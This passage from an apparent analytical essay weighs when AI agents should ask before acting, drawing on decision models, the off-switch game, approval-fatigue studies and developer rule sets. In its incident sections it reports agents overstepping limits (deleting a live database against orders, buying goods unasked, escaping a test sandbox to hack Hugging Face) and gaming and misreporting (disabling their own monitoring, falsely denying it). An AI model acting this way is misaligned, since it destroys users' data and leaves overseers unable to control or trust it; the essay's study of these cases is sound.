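| Asking | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed to act without asking | 0.90 | 0.9998 |

The agent should take the small step without asking, but ask before taking the large one. To act without asking, it needs a confidence of 1 − c/L that it has understood the instruction, where c is the burden of asking and L is the possible loss from a wrong guess. The required confidence gets closer to certainty as L grows.

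If the step is wanted, the principal gets the gain whether the agent acts at once or asks first, so a large gain doesn't justify skipping the question. The gain matters only in choosing between asking and stopping. Asking is better when the expected gain, pg, exceeds the burden of asking, c. A step with a gain of 10 and a 10 percent chance of being wanted has an expected gain of 1, which doesn't justify a question with a burden of 2.

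The model requires more clarity before large actions, much as the major questions doctrine does. But it isn't a claim about what words mean, so the surveys by Tobia and colleagues don't count against it. The value of p is 0.95 in both columns, and only the possible loss changes. Even if "Make sure the kids have fun" can cover bringing in an alligator, the babysitter should call the parents first.

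L measures harm, not size, so the model also supports basing the limit on whether the company could undo a step.

Suppose deleting the archive would save $240 a year, losing records the company needed would cost $50,000, and a question would take $5 of a manager's time. If the agent is 60 percent confident that the company doesn't need the records, deleting them without asking has an expected value of about −$19,900, compared with about $139 for asking first. Even at 99.9 percent confidence, the expected loss from deleting without asking would be $50, ten times the cost of the question.

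If nobody can answer, the agent must either act or stop, and acting is better when p exceeds L/(L + g). That lowers the required confidence from 0.90 to 0.67 for the small step, but only from 0.9998 to 0.999 for the large one. The old cases on ship's masters and mine managers fit this fairly well, since an agent who can't reach the principal has a decent reason to take modest steps alone but little reason to risk ruin. The calculation assumes that stopping does no harm, which would be false if an intruder were copying the company's data.

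### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same three choices to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. It is unsure of U, the value of the action to the person. A person who judges well lets the robot proceed if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative.

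With such a person, waiting is never worse than either of the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U might be positive or negative. The person will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is harmful, so a robot built to serve the person's interests loses nothing by waiting, even if it was highly confident beforehand.

The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts: the expected loss it avoids compared with acting, and the expected gain it keeps compared with stopping. In the ask-or-act model, these are (1 − p)L and pg. If asking carried no penalty, it would be worth 1 for the small step, where the amounts are 1 and 9.5, and 9.5 for the large step, where they are 500 and 9.5. The off-switch game assumes no penalty for waiting. When there is a penalty c, the agent should ask if the smaller amount exceeds c.

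All of this depends on the person judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. If the person's decision were unrelated to U, waiting for it would amount to tossing a coin, and the robot could do at least as well by following its own best guess.

Most people are somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

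σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is quite unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the action's value, but not when the robot is nearly certain and the person is erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

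An agent that is sure of itself and doubts its principal's judgment therefore has a reason to bypass the principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They assume that the robot and the person want the same thing, whereas in the delegation model the agent always prefers to go a little further than the principal would.

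More recent work adds the costs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the choice between acting and asking over a longer interaction and includes the off-switch game as a special case. In one version of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI should ask only if the chance of harm, multiplied by the difference between the harm and the cost of human oversight, exceeds the cost of asking. This is nearly the ask-or-act rule, but it counts reading a question separately from dealing with it. A manager might read a message about the archive in a minute but need an hour to find out whether the auditors want it.

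### What a question costs

*Value of Information* (2026) has a language model estimate how much an answer would improve its work and ask only if the improvement outweighs the user's time and effort in answering. But the burden of a question varies with what else the agent could do and who else is waiting.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who can answer their questions. An agent that is missing information can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

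Searching first saves the person's time, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better to ask. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the company has a written policy on old archives somewhere the agent can look, and each search finds an existing policy half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the policy is less likely to exist, so the second search succeeds with probability 0.21 and, if that fails too, the third with probability 0.14.

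An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. The storage agent could send its question about the archive first, then delete the temporary files while it waits. If it finds the policy in the meantime, it can withdraw the question.

When several agents have questions for the same person, the best order for the questions depends on all the agents together. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each agent's priority separately does not always give the best order. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than the cost of three common rules for when to ask. The simulations assume that the person's answers are always correct.

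### People who approve without reading

Tired or hurried people sometimes approve things they don't want. Let e be the probability that the principal approves a bad step. Asking is then worth pg − (1 − p)eL − c, and it is better than acting only when (1 − p)(1 − e)L exceeds c.

For some kinds of question, e seems to be very high. Coding agents often ask permission before each command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence of inattention.

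Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. People may do better elsewhere, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check. But they would have to do far better for the model's conclusions to change.

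If the principal approves 86.4 percent of bad steps (e = 0.864), asking about the large step is worth −424.5, which is slightly better than acting and much worse than stopping. Asking beats stopping only if the principal approves fewer than 1.5 percent of bad steps. Asking the 86.4 percent principal about the small step isn't worthwhile, because it prevents an expected loss of only about 0.14 and itself subtracts 2. An agent that gets a reflexive "yes" to deleting the archive has therefore gained very little assurance.

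Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 email and travel actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who ruled on every action approved 40 percent of those seven. For example, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants presumably meant some of their approvals, since 30 of the 34 also let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, so the 40 percent doesn't measure only carelessness.

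Another group in Yan's study first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" 81 percent of the time. When asked, they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions. A rule of "ask before deleting" therefore protects the archive only if someone thinks about the question before answering.

Fatigue also makes people turn questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of the 105, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short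 of time. Repeated approval may therefore be a sign of exhaustion, even when a tool treats it as a sign of trust.

Some of this is a sensible change in how users supervise the agent. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage research posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to watch the work as a whole rather than approve each command. That is reasonable when the agent is editing code they can restore, but not when it could permanently delete an archive.

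A needless question therefore takes a minute to answer and also makes the next answer less reliable. If an agent asks about every temporary file, the person answering has less attention left for a question about the archive.

The form of the question probably matters too. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Part of the gap may arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it also suggests that people pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* often found it hard to stay careful, and the study suggests that requests should state whether the user could recover from the action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), irreversible and publicly visible actions seemed to prompt students using an AI agent to demand confirmation more than high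 stakes alone did.

For the storage company, "Allow the agent to run this delete command?" is a poor question. A better one is, "These are customer records from 2019 to 2023, and there is no backup. Deleting them saves $20 a month and is permanent. Do you want to keep them, delete them, or check with legal?" The manager has to read this question to answer it, and can choose to check with legal.

The company could also have software review the request. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a tired person reviewing after the check would have added almost nothing. But with an 11 percent miss rate, the large step in the model still has an average loss of 55 against an average gain of 9.5, so the agent should not take that step until someone has considered it carefully.

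### Do agents notice what they are missing?

An agent can't apply the rule unless it notices there is something to ask about. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators had removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each task. For example, one request was to count "quick" pit stops in a racing database, with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing detail only if the agent asked about it specifically. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

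| Model | Database tasks, complete information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, complete information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models could do the tasks but mostly failed to find out what the tasks required. The GPT models asked too few questions. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks, but only about a third of its questions there were relevant.

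Models have improved a lot within a year, though unevenly. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 and GPT-6 Astra at 65, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 for GPT-5.4. The fairly recent GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved. They don't match the original paper's, so the scoring has probably changed, but the ranking still compares old and new models with each other.

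Models can learn some of this skill through targeted training. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions and identifying missing information. As a result, the model solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a trained model that matched GPT-5's results on unclear programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by focusing on relevant questions that users could answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that specific questions about the task helped most, while questions whose answers were already in the code added little.

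But an agent that asks all its questions at the outset can miss gaps in its instructions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description of a database task without access to the database, its questions covered 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could explore. The storage agent can't ask about an archive it hasn't found yet. It should look through the whole account before changing anything, and then ask.

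HiL-Bench measures whether agents notice gaps, but the only consequence of a wrong guess there is a failed test. The ask-or-act rule also requires an agent to ask more when a mistake would do more harm. Ji and colleagues varied the potential harm, and it made almost no difference. Their agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0 percent when it would have been irreversible and affected a shared or live system.

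When the target was unclear, the same agents did ask more and act somewhat less, but not nearly enough. When the instruction identified the target least clearly, only 8.6 percent of the runs in which an agent acted ended with the right action and nothing more. At those odds, even the small step in the model is worth about −17. The agents seem to have considered p somewhat and L hardly at all. However, the agents ran on fairly weak models, and the test had only two levels of possible harm.

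The strongest recent models may do better. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 31 agents on requests to act on a stored record that other items sometimes depended on. The three newest models always acted when it was safe. Where they had to open the dependent items to find the problem, they did so in 86 to 100 percent of runs, and they never acted when they should not have. Weaker agents sometimes found a problem and went ahead anyway. In one setting, the open model Qwen3.5-27B made irreversible cancellations, and in 63 percent of those runs its closing message mentioned that another record had also matched the request.

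Agents still find it harder to notice missing restrictions than missing goals. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run in which an agent asked something with the same agent's results under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the restrictions were missing, because the agents rarely asked about them.

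The difference makes sense because an agent can tell when it doesn't know which report to write, but an instruction can seem complete even when it omits a retention policy. The storage agent is therefore more likely to ask "Which archive do you mean?" than "Is there a rule against deleting this?" The company can't rely on the agent to ask the second question, which is a good reason to put the rule where the agent will find it.

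### Can the agent's confidence be trusted?

The rule also needs a value for p, but so far agents are mostly not well calibrated. About 90 percent of the things a well-calibrated agent considers 90 percent likely turn out to be true.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of each model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

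| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also a poor guide to which work was good. Given one success and one failure, the reviewing copy gave the success the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Estimates the models made before starting work did slightly better, at 53 to 64 percent, though the differences could be due to chance. Plausible-looking solutions may have made the reviewers overconfident.

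Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs cut the average gap between confidence and results by about 28 percent for GPT and 35 percent for Claude. For GPT, however, this only lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction worked better. More reasoning may not help. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents were overconfident on average on long, specialized tasks, and that the amount of reasoning had virtually no effect on the error.

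These studies concern agents' confidence that the work is correct, not that the principal wanted it. Confidence about what the principal wanted could be more or less reliable, and it is harder to check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to the question of when to ask and reaches a similar conclusion. Agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases, but it should be corrected against real outcomes before anyone reads it as a probability.

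That is good enough for small steps. Suppose the agent claims 92 percent confidence about a step with a possible loss of 20, and the true figure is 70 percent. It acts, which is worth 1, when asking would have been worth 5, so the company loses 4. If this happens often, the company can compare the agent's past claims with what managers wanted and adjust. If managers agreed with only seven in ten of the steps that the agent called 92 percent certain, the company should treat "92 percent" as 70. It can also rank steps by the agent's confidence, so that a supervisor with time for ten questions a day takes the ten the agent is least sure about.

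For large steps, the same correction is practically impossible. The rule there requires 99.98 percent confidence, which means at most two mistakes in 10,000. Even if the agent had made no mistakes, the company would need about 15,000 comparable decisions to establish this with the usual 95 percent statistical confidence, and few companies have that many customer archives to test the agent on. If the agent reports 99.99 percent confidence when the truth is 95 percent, a step that looks worth about 9 is actually worth −490.5.

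The agent's own estimate therefore shouldn't decide whether it may take an irreversible step with a large possible loss. However confident the agent is, the company should require it to get permission from a person who has considered the question. The company can use the model to identify these steps, because that depends on L, which the company can often estimate roughly from the kind of action.

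## What developers tell their agents to do, and what agents have done

The storage company sets rules for its agent, but the developer has usually already trained the model on rules of its own. The developer's rules affect what the agent does when the company's instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules, which combine several of the legal approaches.

### How OpenAI's models should read an instruction

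On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its rules for its models, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes faithfulness as understanding what people want rather than following their instructions word for word.

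This is close to the agency-law rule that an agent must infer what its principal wants, but OpenAI adds a limit. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a purely literal model fails in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may point out what a user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

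An agent that is 60 percent sure the company would want the archive deleted has only a forecast of that kind. A strict reading of the passage would stop the agent from filling any gap, which OpenAI clearly doesn't intend. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

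*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports similar advice that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when anything is unclear, sensitive or expensive. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The agent asks because the payment is unusual, not because it is large. The Missouri judges who ruled on the whiskey salesman's promise reasoned similarly.

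But changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so under almost any rule the agent should ask. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The customer archive would be a more useful example, because deleting it brings a real saving, nothing seems wrong, and a plausible reading of the instructions favors deletion.

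### Whose instruction counts

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. The previous version of its *Model Spec* (2025) puts fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from the application's developer, instructions from the user, and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. A higher instruction overrides a lower one that conflicts with its wording or implied intent. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

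Suppose the storage company builds its own application and puts its retention policy in the developer instructions. If a junior engineer then types "delete the customer archive", the policy overrides the order, even though the order is clear. This protects the company from an employee who had no authority to give it.

The ranking depends on where an instruction appears, though, not on who in the company is entitled to give it. If the legal department types "keep the archive" into a conversation and the finance department later types "delete it", the later message wins, even if legal is responsible for customer records.

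Under the 2025 rules, text that the agent finds while working, such as a web page or a file, has no authority of its own. This protects users from attackers who plant instructions where an agent will read them. It also makes a "legal hold" label on the archive information about what the company wants, not an order, though a sensible agent would still stop on seeing it. The new version's section on using such evidence covers conversations, memories and other context, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Cornelißen adds that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. The company would therefore do better to put its retention policy in the agent's standing instructions than to leave it in a shared folder.

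### What an OpenAI agent may do unasked

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company expects agents to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling the side effects.

The 2025 version required the agent and the user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", meaning which smaller goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. A product's design can establish the scope, or the agent can propose one. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan and book a business trip to London. The agent lists the flights, hotel and transfers it intends to book, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether to go ahead, so that one answer settles many later choices. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users habitually confirm everything, a problem that Anthropic's experiment with permission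 requests later illustrated.

The agent had to ask before acting outside the agreed scope, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. It also had to stop when a time limit ran out, and any agents it started had to work within the same scope.

Another passage was narrower than agency law. The model could pursue goals only in ways that its instructions directly stated or "logically" dictated. For example, it could advise a user about a difficult colleague but could not message the colleague on its own initiative. The human agent who arranged housing for workers at the remote chicken plant might have failed that test, because an instruction to recruit workers doesn't logically require anyone to house them. A human agent's implied authority also covers steps that are merely useful and customary. The narrower rule is easy to defend for contacting other people or spending money,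 but harder for the small steps that OpenAI elsewhere expects agents to work out for themselves.

The 2025 version prohibited hacking, deception, acquiring resources, starting other agents and self-modification unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorized them. Like the lists in power of attorney statutes, this rule singles out actions by type rather than by importance. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

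The 2025 version also addressed loyalty by barring a model from trying to raise OpenAI's revenue, so it could not push a paid plan on a user whose needs the free one already met. But in another example, a developer tells a shopping assistant to steer customers toward the shop's own products, and OpenAI wants the assistant to comply. A customer could therefore still end up with the overpriced phonograph that worried Desai and Riedl.

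### Side effects and irreversible steps

Deleting files falls under a broader duty to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, rather than the 2025 list of prohibited activities. The agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and consider making a backup or doing a trial run before an irreversible one.

When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. This approach is close to the ask-or-act model and has the same weakness. An overconfident agent will underestimate these costs and delete the archive, even though a clear-permission rule would forbid the deletion.

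Two of OpenAI's 2025 examples closely resemble the storage instruction. One, from a list of ways a model could go wrong, is an assistant that deletes every file after a user says "clean up my desktop". In the other, a user asks for help cleaning up email by canceling unread newsletters and deleting promotional messages from the past six months. OpenAI's preferred response is to offer to show the user a list of the newsletters first, and to archive the messages instead of deleting them.

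The email response is stricter than a clear-permission rule, because the user has named both the action and the messages. Even Justice Gorsuch would probably consider that enough. Old advertisements are worth very little, and asking about them uses attention the user may need for a more serious question. If the email program keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the agent could delete them and tell the user they have a month to change their mind.

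OpenAI's 2025 version made control of side effects a root rule, which nobody could override, but the 2026 version makes it a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

OpenAI has in effect adopted a small clear-statement rule. Only explicit words can override a default at this level, whereas hints in the context can override a guideline. "Do whatever you need to" probably wouldn't be explicit enough, just as similar wording in *Attwood* did not give the agent power to accept debts. Under the 2025 rules, however, both developers and users could override these defaults. If that is still so, someone using another company's application might not know that its developer had turned this caution off.

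One related rule, still at the root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's competing AI division, criticizes what Anthropic tells Claude about consciousness in the constitution, but quotes Anthropic's statement that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

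Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider a person's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Such a professional stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do. This is mainly a best-reading approach, and it resembles the objective test in agency law.

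Anthropic recognizes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so it asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making clear, reversible choices. Claude should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the time. The storage agent could therefore move the logs at once and send its question about the archive.

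That guidance stops short of a clear-permission rule, since Claude still has to judge whether a pause is worthwhile. Anthropic comes closer in another provision, which counts it as unsafe for Claude to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A reasonable reading of the instructions, which would have satisfied a court under *Chevron*, is not enough if the company would have refused. But an agent that expects the company to agree can proceed without asking, so this provision alone might not protect the archive from one that is 60 percent confident.

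Anthropic also advises Claude on obstacles in long tasks, such as a failed test or a denied permission. Claude should be wary of reasoning that concludes a safeguard doesn't apply, and it may simply report that it can't do the task as specified. This advice fits the record of agent incidents, several of which involve an agent that went past a limit.

A third set of rules is the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026. *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it covers a chain of command and safeguards for agents. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes its aim as AI that stays firmly under human control instead of acting on its own. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models developed in 2027 and later (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models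 as safety concerns mount*), so it does not apply to the agents companies use now.

### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

An agent can go too far because its instruction was ambiguous, because it ignored a clear limit, or because it had access it didn't need. Better rules for interpreting instructions help only with the first problem, and some of the best-known incidents had little to do with ambiguity.

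In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, described losing a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives while building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted the database after Lemkin had told it to make no further changes, an instruction that does not permit deletion under any theory of interpretation.

The agent also had access it didn't need, since it could change the live database while the application was still under development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation would have protected Lemkin's data however the agent read his instructions. Lemkin did recover the data, although the agent had told him he couldn't. It would be much more serious if an agent wrongly believed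 that a step could be reversed.

Ambiguity played a larger part in a purchase that Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, described in February 2025. Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other fees, without asking him first.

The best reading of Fowler's request is that he wanted to see the options, although "find" can loosely mean "get", especially in a request that mentions delivery. Even if he wanted to buy, he had asked for the cheapest eggs, and $31.43 was far too much. Operator also placed the order without asking for approval, which OpenAI had designed it to do. And it had access to an account it could use to pay. If Fowler had withheld that access, the misreading would have led only to a bad recommendation.

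### Breaking out of a test

A more serious incident took place in July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, got onto the internet, and then hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts developers' code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Even if nobody told the models to leave Hugging Face alone, they should not have needed that instruction. A cybersecurity test presumably gives a model permission to attack the targets in the test and to take the steps needed to do so. Under Justice Story's rule, breaking into an unrelated company would be a separate subject, not an incidental power. The isolated environment was also a clear limit in itself.

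OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec already prohibited hacking without explicit authorization and told models to treat side effects as real even during evaluations. The models broke these published rules, so the failure did not come from a lack of written guidance. OpenAI acknowledged with both the 2025 and 2026 versions that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

The lesson from Replit was that limiting access is usually more reliable than hoping an agent reads its instructions well, but in this incident OpenAI had tried to limit access and the models got past the barrier. A storage company can reasonably rely on file permissions to stop an agent that misreads "clean up", but they may do less to stop a very capable agent that looks for a way around them.

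### Routine instructions taken as permission

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases that look more like problems of interpretation. Its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so, as Constantin also mentions. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the behavior might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

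Whatever the cause, the agents read their instructions badly, because people who give routine instructions rarely mean to reduce the supervision of whoever carries them out. A supervisor would reject that reading whether they wanted the best reading or would accept any reasonable one. A rule requiring clear permission would also have forbidden the step, if the agents had applied it.

It is harder to tell whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or understood them and went ahead anyway. The false denial makes an honest misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out, since models also make mistakes when describing their own work. Examples of correctly interpreted instructions might help an agent that misread its authority, but an agent that knew better would need training that rewards it for stopping.

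OpenAI can deal with the access problem before it settles that question. Agents doing routine work presumably don't need the power to change the systems that monitor them. In the 2026 Model Spec, published nine days after this report, OpenAI also tells its models not to get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Judging by the July incident, a written rule alone won't be enough.

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers can learn from these cases what to look for. But the count doesn't show how common such behavior is, because it omits cases OpenAI failed to detect or chose not to publish, as well as the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble.

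### How often agents exceed their instructions

OpenAI does measure how often its models follow the Model Spec overall. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports these results, which predate the October 2026 version:

| Model | Overall compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Every model from GPT-5 onward did better than the two older ones, and models that reason before answering generally did better than instant models from around the same time. OpenAI also found that models got better at following the chain of command. The trend isn't perfectly steady, since GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking.

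These figures don't measure how often models overstep, because the tests cover everything from safety to personality and tone. A model could lose points for an unsuitable tone without ever touching a file it shouldn't, or score well overall and still occasionally make a disastrous deletion. Scoring also involves interpretation, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, leading models often disagreed about whether a response complied with OpenAI's rules.

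Tests of agents' actions give widely varying results, from the poor record of the agents in the study by Ji and colleagues to the clean record of the newest models in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. The models and tasks differed, so neither result is a general rate of overstepping that a company could apply to its own storage account.

The company could get a more useful measurement by running its agent repeatedly on a copy of the account, with the actual instruction and a few traps, such as an old archive under a legal hold. It should record the three kinds of failure separately. If the agent deletes the archive because it misread "clean up", the company can improve the wording. If the agent deletes the archive after reading the legal hold, better wording probably won't help, and the company should restrict the agent's access or choose another agent.

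Suppose the agent completes 300 such runs without a wrongful deletion. The company could then be 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrongful deletions under those conditions was below about 1 percent. That would be a good result, and a useful way to compare two agents. But if a wrongful deletion cost $50,000, a 1 percent chance of one would mean an expected loss of $500 per run, more than the $240 a year the company would save by deleting the archive. It would make sense to withhold the agent's power to delete the archive even after a perfect trial.

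## Can a large action be defined, and can the limit be avoided?

The storage company knows the customer archive exists, so it can withhold its agent's power to delete the archive. But a rule requiring clear permission for large actions also has to cover steps that nobody thought to list. The rule works only if the agent and the supervisor can recognize a large step, and if the agent can't reach the same result through many small ones.

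### What counts as vast

The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for "vast economic and political significance". In *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Hemel collects the factors the Court has mentioned. They include the number of people affected (84 million in a case about COVID-19 vaccination and testing at work), the cost to taxpayers (at least $469 billion for the student debt plan), the area and the number of industries covered, past practice, and the government agency's expertise.

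No opinion explains how to combine these factors. In 2022 the Court blocked the rule on vaccination and testing at work, but in *Biden v. Missouri* it allowed a vaccination requirement for hospitals that take Medicare or Medicaid money. The dissenters in the hospital case said the case raised a question of vast significance, while the majority didn't mention the doctrine.

Levin writes in *The Major Questions Doctrine* that it is unsettled which decisions are significant enough to trigger the doctrine, whether something else, such as political impact alone, can trigger it, and how specific the permission must be. He accepts that many legal tests call for judgment, but objects that the Court had described many major questions without identifying any question that was not major. He also worries that judges can use such a loose test to favor their own politics, because nearly all the decisions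 had gone against regulation. The 2026 ruling against a Republican President's tariffs slightly weakens that criticism, although only three justices relied on the doctrine.

Supporters of the doctrine concede part of this. Brian Chen and Samuel Estreicher write in *The New Nondelegation* (2024) that the doctrine's "metes and bounds remain undetermined". Capozzi (2025) thinks courts can work out the limits case by case, as they do in the common law.

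Courts can work out limits gradually because most of these lawsuits are filed before the rule takes effect. A company that did the same might lose an archive each time it learned where a limit should be. But the company only needs a test that suits its own agent's work, which should be easier to find than one for the whole federal government.

### Five tests for four actions

The company could judge an action's size by money, reversibility, the number of people affected, past practice, or whether the agent gains new access or powers. Suppose the old logs make up most of the storage bill and the company has never moved any. Using these tests, the company would classify the four original actions as follows.

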